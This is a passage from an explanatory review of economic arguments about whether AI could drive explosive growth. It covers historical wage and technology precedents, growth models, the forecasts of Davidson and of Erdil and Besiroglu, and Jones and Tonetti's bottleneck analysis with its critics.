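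Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from this that automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks in which workers are productive, or leads to enough hiring in related industries. Even then, they argue, wages are unlikely to rise if workers cannot push for their share. British workers had little means of doing so, because Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824 and very few workers could vote before 1867.

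Those dates are also a problem for the argument. Real wages began to rise steadily around 1840, a generation before most urban working men could vote and before unions had secure legal standing. Allen's model produces the turn at about the right time from investment alone, with no change in bargaining power. Population growth is another possible explanation for the earlier stagnation. Britain's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which would normally have pushed wages down. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth during such a surge may have been a good outcome.

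Later history gives Acemoglu and Johnson more support. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds a second period, after 1970, when average real wages in Britain and the United States stayed flat while output per worker grew. Capital was not short then, and unions were losing members. However, American workers did very well in the 1920s, when their unions were weak. The end of mass immigration had made workers scarce, which gave them bargaining power without organisation. Institutions probably affected how much workers received and how soon, but the British case does not show that they decided it, since no bargain could have protected the hand weavers for long once power looms did their work more cheaply.

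### What the innovators kept

The profits in Allen's figures went to owners of capital, few of whom had invented anything. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) asked how much innovators themselves keep. "Schumpeterian" profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits a firm earns from an innovation above the normal return on its capital.

His method starts from the fact that an innovation lowers the cost of making something. If the innovator keeps the whole benefit, the price stays the same and profits rise. If rivals copy the innovation at once, the price falls by as much as the cost and customers get the whole benefit. Comparing productivity with prices and profits therefore gives the share that innovators keep at first. He also needs to know how quickly they lose that share as patents expire and rivals catch up.

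In the first version of the study (2004), Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business between 1948 and 2001 initially received about 7% of the value of an innovation, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year. At those rates, an innovation that saves $100 a year would earn its owner $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while the economy would still save $100 every year. He estimated that innovators received about 2.2% of an innovation's value over its whole life.

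The 2.2% share is an average over everything that raised productivity, including publicly funded science and small improvements that nobody could have patented. Some firms have kept far more, and a few AI companies might do so if their rivals could not match them. Even the average share would be worth more than $200 billion a year if AI raised world output by 10%.

### Countries that industrialised late

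In the 1760s, English and Indian weavers used much the same looms, although English wages were far higher. Allen notes that by the late 19th century, British and American factories used power looms while poor countries still used handlooms. Labour-saving machines save less money where wages are low, so Indian employers had less reason to buy them. Indian weavers also had to compete with British machine-made cloth. By Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, income per person in Britain was about three times India's in 1820 and about seven times in 1913. India's income rose a little over that period, and the gap widened mostly because Britain's economy grew.

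Latecomers had some advantages. Britain electrified its factories faster than the United States had because it could avoid American mistakes, and Japan moved quickly from steam to electric motors. Both countries already had engineers, managers and investors who could use the technology when it arrived. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases a theory of national power on this ability to spread a technology through an economy.

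### How far the precedents apply to AI

Much of what delayed electricity could also delay AI. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves its procedures alone is doing what factory owners did when they attached a motor to the old shafts. David and Wright thought personal computers had a similar problem, because firms handed out a general-purpose machine without tying it closely to particular tasks. A client will still wait a week for a contract that AI drafts in a minute if a lawyer takes that long to approve it.

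People often cite the dynamo to explain why a new technology has not yet raised productivity. David and Wright thought this comparison could show that disappointment with computers was premature, but warned that it could not show that a surge had to follow. A technology that will never raise productivity much can look just like the dynamo did in 1900. Historians also select general-purpose technologies after seeing which ones succeeded, so the precedents are skewed towards successes.

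Faster distribution is one reason to expect AI to raise growth sooner than earlier technologies did. Britain took sixty years to install 160,000 horsepower of steam, while a new AI model can reach every user of an existing service on the day of its release. But software was already easy to copy in the 1980s, and firms still needed years to reorganise around it. AI also needs data centres and power stations, which take time to build.

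AI might do some of the inventing and reorganising itself, which is a more serious reason to doubt the precedents. People had to work out the theory of heat and the design of boilers before steam engines became efficient, and they had to lay out the factories that used electric power. An AI system that could do research might improve its successors. One that could redesign a firm's procedures and write the software for them would shorten the delay that David described. If AI can do these things well, the earlier technologies are a poor guide to how soon it will raise growth and by how much.

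Wages may not follow the historical pattern either. In Allen's account, British pay recovered because machines still needed workers, so investment eventually made labour the scarce input. Investment in AI that could do a worker's whole job would not have this effect.

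## Why automating labour could make growth accelerate

Davidson attributes steady growth since about 1880 to a growing number of researchers, which has made up for ideas getting harder to find. This explanation comes from a standard model in growth economics, which also implies that growth could become much faster if machines replaced workers. The dispute is mostly about whether the model's equations would still hold in such an economy.

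### Researchers and ideas

Economists call this model semi-endogenous. "Endogenous" means that it accounts for new technology instead of taking it as given, and "semi" that it still takes population growth as given. In a simple form, the yearly improvement in technology is

ΔA = c × R × A^φ

where A is technology, measured as TFP, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent φ describes how the technology people already have affects further research. If φ is one, the same researchers can raise technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is lower, ideas get harder to find, and in the long run technology grows at 1/(1−φ) times the rate at which the number of researchers grows.

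Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They used about 80 years of American data and, according to Davidson, put φ at −2.1. At that value, research effort must grow by 3.1% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. Once technology has doubled, maintaining the same growth rate takes more than eight times as much research. The decline is much gentler in some fields, such as computer hardware, where they found a φ of 0.8. Each doubling of hardware performance therefore requires only about 15% more research to maintain the pace.

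In this model, long-run growth cannot be far above the growth rate of the population, because researchers are people. Automation could remove that limit.

### When machines do the work

In the textbook equation for output, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), investment adds to capital (K) but not to labour (L). If capital's share of income (α) is 40%, doubling capital raises output by only 32%. Each unit of capital then produces a third less than before, so growth from investment alone fades.

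Suppose instead that machines can do everything workers do. Investment now adds to labour as well as capital, so doubling the machines doubles output. The equation becomes Y = A × K, and the growth rate is

g = s × A − δ

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, A is output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Take an economy that saves 25% of its output, has capital worth three years of output and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Its growth rate is 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3%. With a fixed workforce and no new technology, one doubling of capital would reduce the growth of capital from 3.3% to 0.5%. In the automated economy it would stay at 3.3%, and better technology would raise it:

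| Output per unit of capital | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| One-third (capital worth three years of output) | 3.3% |
| Twice as much | 11.7% |
| Three times as much | 20% |
| 4.2 times as much | 30% |

In this example, full automation therefore produces explosive growth only if output per unit of capital also rises about fourfold. That would take about 120 years if technology improved by 1.2% a year, but 29 years at 5%. Growth also depends on saving, since an economy that saved 15% would only replace the machines that wore out. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) studies when the income from machines and other accumulable inputs provides enough saving to pay for further automation.

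### When machines also do the research

If machines can also do research, a larger economy can improve its technology faster. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if the return to research and the return to scale add up to more than one. The return to research is 0.32 on Bloom's estimate, which means that doubling research effort would eventually multiply the level of technology by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. The return to scale, d, is one if doubling all the accumulable inputs doubles output.

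With full automation and a d of one, the sum is 1.32. An economy that doubled its machines and its research would then produce 2.5 times as much output, so it could more than double its investment in the next round. Today only capital can be accumulated, which puts d at about 0.4 and the sum at no more than 0.72. Growth can therefore be steady now and accelerate after automation, even if ideas remain just as hard to find. Growth would still accelerate if fixed inputs such as land reduced d to 0.7.

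Davidson analyses a case in which machines do only part of the work. Growth accelerates if capital's share of income rises above about 75% in both production and research, compared with about 40% now. He thought that unlikely within two decades but possible by 2100. His calculation sets the elasticity of substitution at one. If it were lower, the tasks that still needed people could limit output. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives runaway growth without assuming that capital easily replaces labour in a given set of tasks. In its model, accumulating data and capital keeps widening the range of tasks that machines can do.

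Automating research alone might not make growth accelerate. If machines did all the research but people still produced the goods and services, growth would slow over time if φ were below zero, because ideas would get harder to find faster than the number of machines grew. Davidson's main reply is that the machine researchers would also work out how to automate production. Returns to research on AI itself may also fall less steeply, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that a semi-endogenous model allows accelerating progress when AI systems improve their own efficiency.

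### Davidson's estimate

Davidson's colleague Cotra had estimated an 80% chance that AI would raise world growth to 20–30% a year by 2100. Davidson examined whether economics gave strong grounds for dismissing such a high estimate and concluded that it didn't. Many standard growth models produced explosive growth with realistic parameter values once he assumed that AI could replace workers.

His own probability of explosive growth by 2100 was about 30%, which he reached in steps:

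- He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 there would be AI able to do any task a top worker could do remotely. He expected such AI to lead quickly to capable robots.
- If so, he gave an 80% chance that AI would tend to produce explosive growth.
- He gave a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it.

Multiplying the last two gives 60%, and multiplying by the first as well gives 27%. A small allowance for causes other than AI brings the total close to 30%. His figure conditional on advanced AI is 60%, though Erdil and Besiroglu describe his 30% as the conditional one.

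He wrote that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He thought slow growth was the most likely outcome, with a 40% chance that income per person would grow by less than about 1.5% a year for the rest of the century. The 45% estimate is the most likely to be out of date because it comes from 2021, before today's chatbots and coding agents. Someone who now felt certain of such AI by 2080 would get 60% by following the rest of his reasoning. But the bottleneck figure is weak too, because he had done very little research on it.

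### Three routes and nine objections

In a paper revised in 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu, who also had funding from Open Philanthropy, first give the increasing-returns argument for explosive growth. Their second argument is that once AI can do the work, growth could be explosive without any further new technology, if digital workers are cheap enough. They assume that AI could match a person with as much computation as a human brain uses, about 10^15 operations a second on one estimate. At the hardware prices they used, each digital worker would cost about $15,000. Output could then grow by 30% a year if the economy saved 20% of its income.

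This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the true number were 10^16, a digital worker would cost $150,000, and even saving all income would barely be enough. The $15,000 estimate also leaves out robot bodies and any rise in chip prices as demand grows. If machines wore out at 30% a year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40%. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and if that trend continued, a tenfold error would delay the result by less than a decade.

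Their third argument is that a single large increase in output would count as explosive growth if it happened quickly. In one example, AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, workers move to the other 10%, and output rises a hundredfold. That would mean growth of 58% a year if it took ten years, but only 6% a year if it took eighty. They consider this the least robust of the three arguments, since nobody knows what share of tasks would remain or how long automation would take.

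They then consider nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen. For each they give a verbal judgment, which their scale translates into a range of probabilities:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains are too large for strict worldwide rules to last |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | There is room for a great deal of expansion |
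| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | A gap of more than 30–40 years is unlikely, and the last tasks to be automated add the most |
| AI is hard to control or rely on | 10–33% | People would have to stay in a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Official figures have shown little consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Cheap digital workers could still raise output quickly |
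| People prefer human services | 1–10% | Such services are too small a share of the economy |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | They did not make labour accumulable |
| The laws of physics limit output | 1–10% | The economy is still far from those limits |

If the nine objections were independent, these ranges would imply a 9% to 57% chance that all nine fail. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent. If AI proved very good at solving problems, for example, it would help to overcome several of the obstacles at once, which makes it more likely that all nine fail. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

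Their introduction also gives roughly even odds, but for widespread automation and explosive growth both happening. The two statements agree only if such AI is almost certain to arrive this century. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper by the research organisation where both worked, puts the joint odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". The nine ranges are judgments, so the final figure summarises what two well-informed people believe and is not a result of the growth models.

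### Whether more machines would mean more output

In his review of Davidson's report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones found 30% growth very unlikely. One of his objections, that adding machines often doesn't give people more of what they want, applies directly to the step from Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α) to Y = A × K. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anybody across town faster, and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel would require inventing a new kind of vehicle and building the infrastructure for it. Research can also involve waiting, for example if an AI system needs a bigger particle collider to test a theory and people or machines have to build it first.

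Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge a similar problem with their digital workers. Doubling the population along with everything else would double output, but doubling what each person consumes may be harder. They reply that rich people already consume far more than everyone else, so output could rise a long way without new kinds of goods. Davidson compared average world income, about $10,000 a year, with the more than $1 million that some people spent. Bringing everyone up to $1 million would multiply output a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth.

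Jones answered that much of this would be catch-up growth in poor countries, where corruption, conflict and weak property rights have held growth back, and that AI may not remove these obstacles. Some of what the rich buy is also scarce by nature. Machines could build eight billion large houses, but there are too few quiet beaches near big cities to put them all on.

Jones also disputed the historical argument that growth has risen tenfold before and so could do it again. The ratio depends on how slow ancient growth was, which nobody knows well, and if it was close to zero the ratio could be almost anything. Growth has risen by about three percentage points since then, and nothing in history resembles a rise of thirty. Davidson accepted that the ratio was fragile but replied that an economist in 1600 could have ruled out 3% growth by the same reasoning. This is a good answer to anyone who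 dismisses 30% growth out of hand, but it gives little reason to expect such growth.

Jones and Davidson were closer to agreement by the end of the exchange. Jones found it hard to imagine 30% growth lasting 25 years, which would make people about 700 times richer, but he thought a limited period such as a decade was more plausible. Davidson agreed that explosive growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last, and his forecast required only a little more than ten years of it.

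### Regulation

Governments could limit very large training runs, require human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data away from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are more likely to delay AI than prevent it. As software and chips improve, developers need less money and equipment to build the same system, so governments would have to monitor more people. Erdil and Besiroglu compare such regulation to nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons.

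They also cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology from other countries by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and people out from the 1780s onwards, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This is good evidence that governments struggle to keep a valuable technology from foreigners, but much weaker evidence that they would fail to restrict one at home, where they can inspect hospitals and license lawyers.

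Jones expects strong resistance from people who would lose out. Airlines would not want their aircraft to become worthless, and doctors and public-sector unions would defend their jobs. Davidson replies that one region with looser rules would be enough, because it would grow until others copied it or its economy dominated the world's. If a country with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would take about 13 years to reach half of world output, and world growth would then be about 16%.

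Restrictions could also prevent explosive growth without stopping automation. If automation eventually raised output 10,000-fold, but rules or technical difficulties spread that increase evenly over 80 years, growth would be about 12% a year. This would be very high by historical standards, but well below the threshold for explosive growth.

### Land, energy and the speed of construction

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people now use. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before sunlight or land became a hard limit, even if nobody learned to use them more efficiently.

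At 30% growth, the economy would use up a hundredfold margin in less than 18 years. The figures therefore support Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that these limits would not prevent explosive growth from starting, but they also suggest that such growth would be short without large gains in efficiency. The true margin could be smaller, since capturing most of the sunlight would mean covering farmland and oceans with solar panels.

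Construction speed may matter sooner. China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year, with occasional peaks near 15%, while mostly installing technology that other countries had already developed. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI could help to double the peak rate. They also test a delay of a few years between investment and working machines, and find that it cuts growth to about 60% of what it would otherwise have been. They regard this effect as small compared with the other uncertainties. But the delay would reduce 30% growth to about 19%, so an economy that only just met the threshold would fall short.

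Some other shortage that nobody has identified could appear. Erdil and Besiroglu started with a 40% chance of this, based on how far growth had accelerated in the past before population growth became a constraint. They lowered that estimate because they could not find a specific input that looked scarce enough. Their failure to find one offers limited reassurance, because an unknown shortage is hard to identify in advance.

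### How well economists have tested the models

Davidson gave semi-endogenous models about 75% of the weight in explaining modern growth, largely because most other models produce steady growth only if some number has exactly the right value. For example, if the number of researchers is constant in the equation for ideas, technology becomes infinite at a definite date when φ is slightly above one, and growth fades away when φ is slightly below one. A model published in 2020 by the economist Pietro Peretto avoids this problem, but in that model output would become infinite if a government banned new firms.

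The weakness of a rival theory is only indirect support, and Davidson admits that the direct evidence is thin. One test, in Kremer's 1993 paper, compares five regions that rising seas had separated about 10,000 years before: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology were in the same order as their original populations. The chance of this match occurring at random is 1 in 120. But the more populous regions were also larger and had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the ranking may not be due to the number of people having ideas.

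Comparing modern countries is even less helpful, because they share ideas. Belgium's growth does not come mainly from Belgian inventions, so its growth rate is weak evidence about whether a larger population produces faster progress. Studies of 20th-century data have also reached conflicting conclusions about which growth model fits best.

Even a model that fitted the past century perfectly would not settle whether automating labour would accelerate growth, because the data include no modern economy in which labour could be accumulated as capital can. Davidson first put the chance that AI able to replace workers would tend to produce explosive growth at 90%, then reduced it to 80% in case the models fail under those conditions. The historical data don't show how large that reduction should be.

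## Why bottlenecks could keep growth slow

In the models that produce explosive growth, machines take over all or nearly all human work. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University (not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report), thinks that even a small share of work that machines can't do could hold growth down for decades. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will speed up, but he expects the speed-up to take much longer than many people in the AI industry do.

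OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects some of the industry's forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth rates could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

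### When every task is needed

Jones's argument rests on weak links, which are tasks that remain slow or costly and so limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, known as O-rings, brittle enough to leak, and better engines would not have saved it. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, traces the economic version of the idea to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of development.

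Economists write total output as

Y = [Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, αᵢ is the task's weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. When σ is below one, every task is indispensable.

In an economy with two equally important tasks, 100 units of each, and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them, output is 100. Doubling the first task raises output to 133, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 182. Even an unlimited amount would raise output only to 200, and after that the economy could grow only by doing more of the second task. If σ were one or higher, an unlimited amount of the first task would make output unlimited too.

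So a great deal depends on σ, which nobody can observe directly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets it at 0.3. Most estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. In the paper's model, that number is a ceiling on σ, because firms can also shift whole tasks from people to machines. A review of the literature put the average estimate at 0.3, two recent studies found 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7, and Allen's figure for industrialising Britain was 0.2. A σ of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable choice, but these studies don't exclude 0.5.

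Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected when σ is below one. This is decent evidence about computers doing the jobs they already did, but weaker evidence about machines that move into new tasks, since automating more tasks raises capital's share of income in the same model.

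### What free software would add

Suppose AI performed everything that software does today, in unlimited quantity, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP spent on the automated tasks. Software is about 2% of American GDP. With a σ of 0.5 the exponent is one, so unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% richer. With a σ of 0.3 the gain would be less than 1%.

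The formula gives these results for larger shares:

| Share of GDP automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One-half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer, so they use one-third of GDP as a rough figure for such work. At their preferred σ, infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by just under 20%. Conversable Economist reports a similar figure, 19%, from Jones's published essay, but there cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, which matches a σ of 0.2.

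These gains look tiny partly because the calculation assumes that nothing else changes, including where people work, so the accountants and programmers whose tasks AI takes over produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, with the same stock of machines, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 48%. That is optimistic, since few accountants could quickly become good electricians, but assuming they stay idle for ever is too pessimistic. The movement of workers also helps to explain the hundredfold rise in output that Erdil and Besiroglu get from automating 90% of tasks. At a σ of 0.5, the formula gives a hundredfold gain if everyone moves to the other 10% and a tenfold gain if nobody does.

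The effect on growth also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. If a 19% gain arrived within ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the usual American rate.

Amodei's figures are much harder to reach this way. Growth of 10% a year for a decade multiplies output by 2.6. For automation alone to supply that growth with σ at 0.3, AI would have to make tasks worth 89% of GDP free within the decade. The required share would be 49% if all the people and machines it released became equally productive in the remaining tasks.

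*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an op-ed from Oxford in The Korea Times, applies a rougher version of the argument to whole industries. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. If there are weak links and nobody changes jobs, the gain would be nearer 8–11%. But dividing industries into those AI can improve and those it can't is crude, because builders and care homes also keep accounts and plan schedules.

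The op-ed argues more convincingly that if AI helps people with chronic diseases live longer while progress on dementia lags behind, more of the workforce will have to look after them. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease. As machines make most things cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever still takes human time, and the whole economy's productivity growth slows towards the rate in those activities.

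### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation has already contributed. In their model, a firm gives each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. It switches at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while the person hardly does. TFP growth is then

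baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

where baseline growth is human improvement plus everything else that raises productivity, such as better-quality goods.

In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth, which reflects how fast people improved, was at most −0.1% a year, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Multiplying 3.6 by 35% gives about 1.3, so the improvement of machines accounts for all of the growth. The low figure for people excludes the effect of education, which official statistics count separately, and covers only what people do without machines. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate today could invert a matrix by hand much better than one in 1950.

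To get these numbers, they needed to know how much of the work machines were doing at each date, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool first listed tasks that had been essential to an industry throughout the period and that people could in principle do, then estimated how far each had been automated, decade by decade. By this measure, machines performed a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

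The best-known result comes from estimating how much productivity would have grown if automation had stopped spreading in 1950. Machines and people still improve at their actual rates, but machines take on no task that people still did in 1950. This removes 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. As machines improved, their fixed set of tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42% in 2023. Further improvements in those machines would then have added little to growth. Freezing automation in 1987 removes about half of later TFP growth in retailing and software, and a fifth in computer manufacturing.

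Without automation, though, inventors would have had much less reason to keep improving the machines. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this and treat the test as an accounting exercise.

The ChatGPT estimates are a bigger worry, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". When they halve ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the growth lost in the freezing test. The loss also depends on σ, rising from at least 57% with a σ of 0.1 to at least 134% with a σ of 0.5. A loss of more than 100% would mean that productivity fell. Automation was probably important to past growth under any of these assumptions, but the 87% figure is much less certain than it looks.

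It has also changed between drafts. The March 2026 version is the source of the figures above, and Jones and Tonetti had warned in January that their numbers were likely to change:

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people, across sectors | at least 5 points | at least 3 points |
| TFP growth since 1950 lost by freezing automation | essentially all | 87% |
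| Extra income in 2060 from faster growth | 19% | 13% |

Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, put automation's share of past growth at "around half".

### Two simulated futures

The second half of the paper runs the model forward in time. Part of output now funds research, which improves the machines, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers. Machines also do some of the research, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

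In one simulation, machines continue to improve at their historical pace. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. By contrast, in the extreme scenario that Korinek and his co-authors built for Anthropic, American output grows by 15% in 2030.

In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

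Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about those last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth ultimately falls to the rate at which people improve, a rate set at 0.5% a year in the simulations, based on introspection. In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If the historical pattern continues, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In that simulation, whether a few tasks will always need a person therefore hardly matters for growth before 2100, though it matters enormously afterwards.

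The middle case also shows how close the historical pattern is to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ, for the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and explodes if it is above one. They give an approximation:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of output

If people improve by 0.5% a year, output grows by 3% a year, and σ is 0.3, the threshold is an automation rate of about 1.75% a year, just above the historical rate of 1.7%. The full calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer pattern. In the January draft, the main simulation was above the threshold.

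Whether Φ is slightly above or below one makes little difference for a long time. With a Φ of 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. Even with a Φ of 2.06, the explosion comes forty years after the simulation starts in 2020.

Jones and Tonetti call both accelerations remarkably slow, which is a fair reply to people who expect 30% growth within ten years. But in the computer simulation, radical change still comes before 2100, within the working life of someone who is thirty today. They regard their two simulations as extremes and expect something in between, which covers most of the range in dispute. In lecture slides from February 2026, Jones likewise expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

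Harm from AI may also come sooner than the economic gains. Production depends on many steps that must all work, so someone who used AI to disrupt one of them, for example by hacking the financial system, could do great damage long before AI had improved all the others. Jones gives this as a reason for concern even if growth stays slow.

### Lower estimates from 2024

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower figure. He calculated the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each, as Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* explains. He assumed that about a fifth of American work tasks were exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate about a quarter of those soon, which leaves about 5% of all tasks. Jones and Tonetti report his result as an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points in annual TFP growth over the next decade,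 or less than 1% in total. With these rounded inputs, that total implies an average saving of less than 20% of a task's cost.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Small changes in the inputs can produce a gap this large. For example, a saving of 35% on all the exposed tasks would give 7%. Goldman Sachs projects a gain of about 1.5 points a year.

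The assumption that has held up worst is that AI can profitably take over only a quarter of the exposed tasks. According to Jones's slides, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. For programming, at least, the one-quarter figure is now hard to defend. The assumed saving per task is harder to judge from an exam, because a programmer at work also has to find out what the customer wants and persuade colleagues to accept the changes. If automating a task saves 20% and firms automate half of the exposed tasks instead of a quarter, the gain over the decade doubles to 2%, which is still small.

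Multiplying tasks by cost savings also counts only the gains from doing existing work more cheaply. It leaves out anything AI might invent, such as a new drug or a better battery. The method is therefore reasonable for the next few years but much less useful for the rest of the century.

### Whether past automation sets the pace

AI researchers who read Jones and Tonetti's paper tend to object that it contains little about AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) writes that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. He accepts the paper as an account of past growth but doubts that it will change many optimists' minds about the future.

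Most of his objections concern the feedback. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would aim their research at the weak links, because they could make the most money by improving those. The model also cannot represent AI research that speeds up further AI research, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from any others. And AI might make research itself more productive, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier results, whereas the paper takes its figures for research from past data.

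Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. They would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. Another change would let people and machines share a task. In the paper, each task is done entirely by people or entirely by machines, so a better machine never makes a person better at a bottleneck task. He admits that such extensions are vastly easier to propose than to build.

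In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate whenever it pays, so the pace of automation is a result of the model rather than simply an assumption. But the pace also depends on how fast machines improve and how much harder each further task is to automate, and Jones and Tonetti fitted both to data since 1950. Their computer simulation changes the speed of improvement but keeps the historical pattern of difficulty. That pattern may no longer hold if AI can learn many different kinds of work at once.

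This is the main complaint in Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when developers moved from single-purpose systems to ones that apply what they learn from one task to another. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. He cites a later version of the paper, with a σ of 0.2 and growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but he expects growth of at least 30% by then.

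Much of the disagreement is about robots. Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He thinks the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering, and that the trends in tests of mental work will carry over to physical work. The second claim is weakly supported, because software can write good code without any of the physical skills needed to lift a patient out of bed.

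If he is right about robots, though, he doesn't need a different growth model, because Jones and Tonetti's own equations produce explosive growth once machines can do every task. He also accepts that new weak links, such as energy, would then limit growth. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and slow-moving organisations, which did much to delay the gains from electricity.

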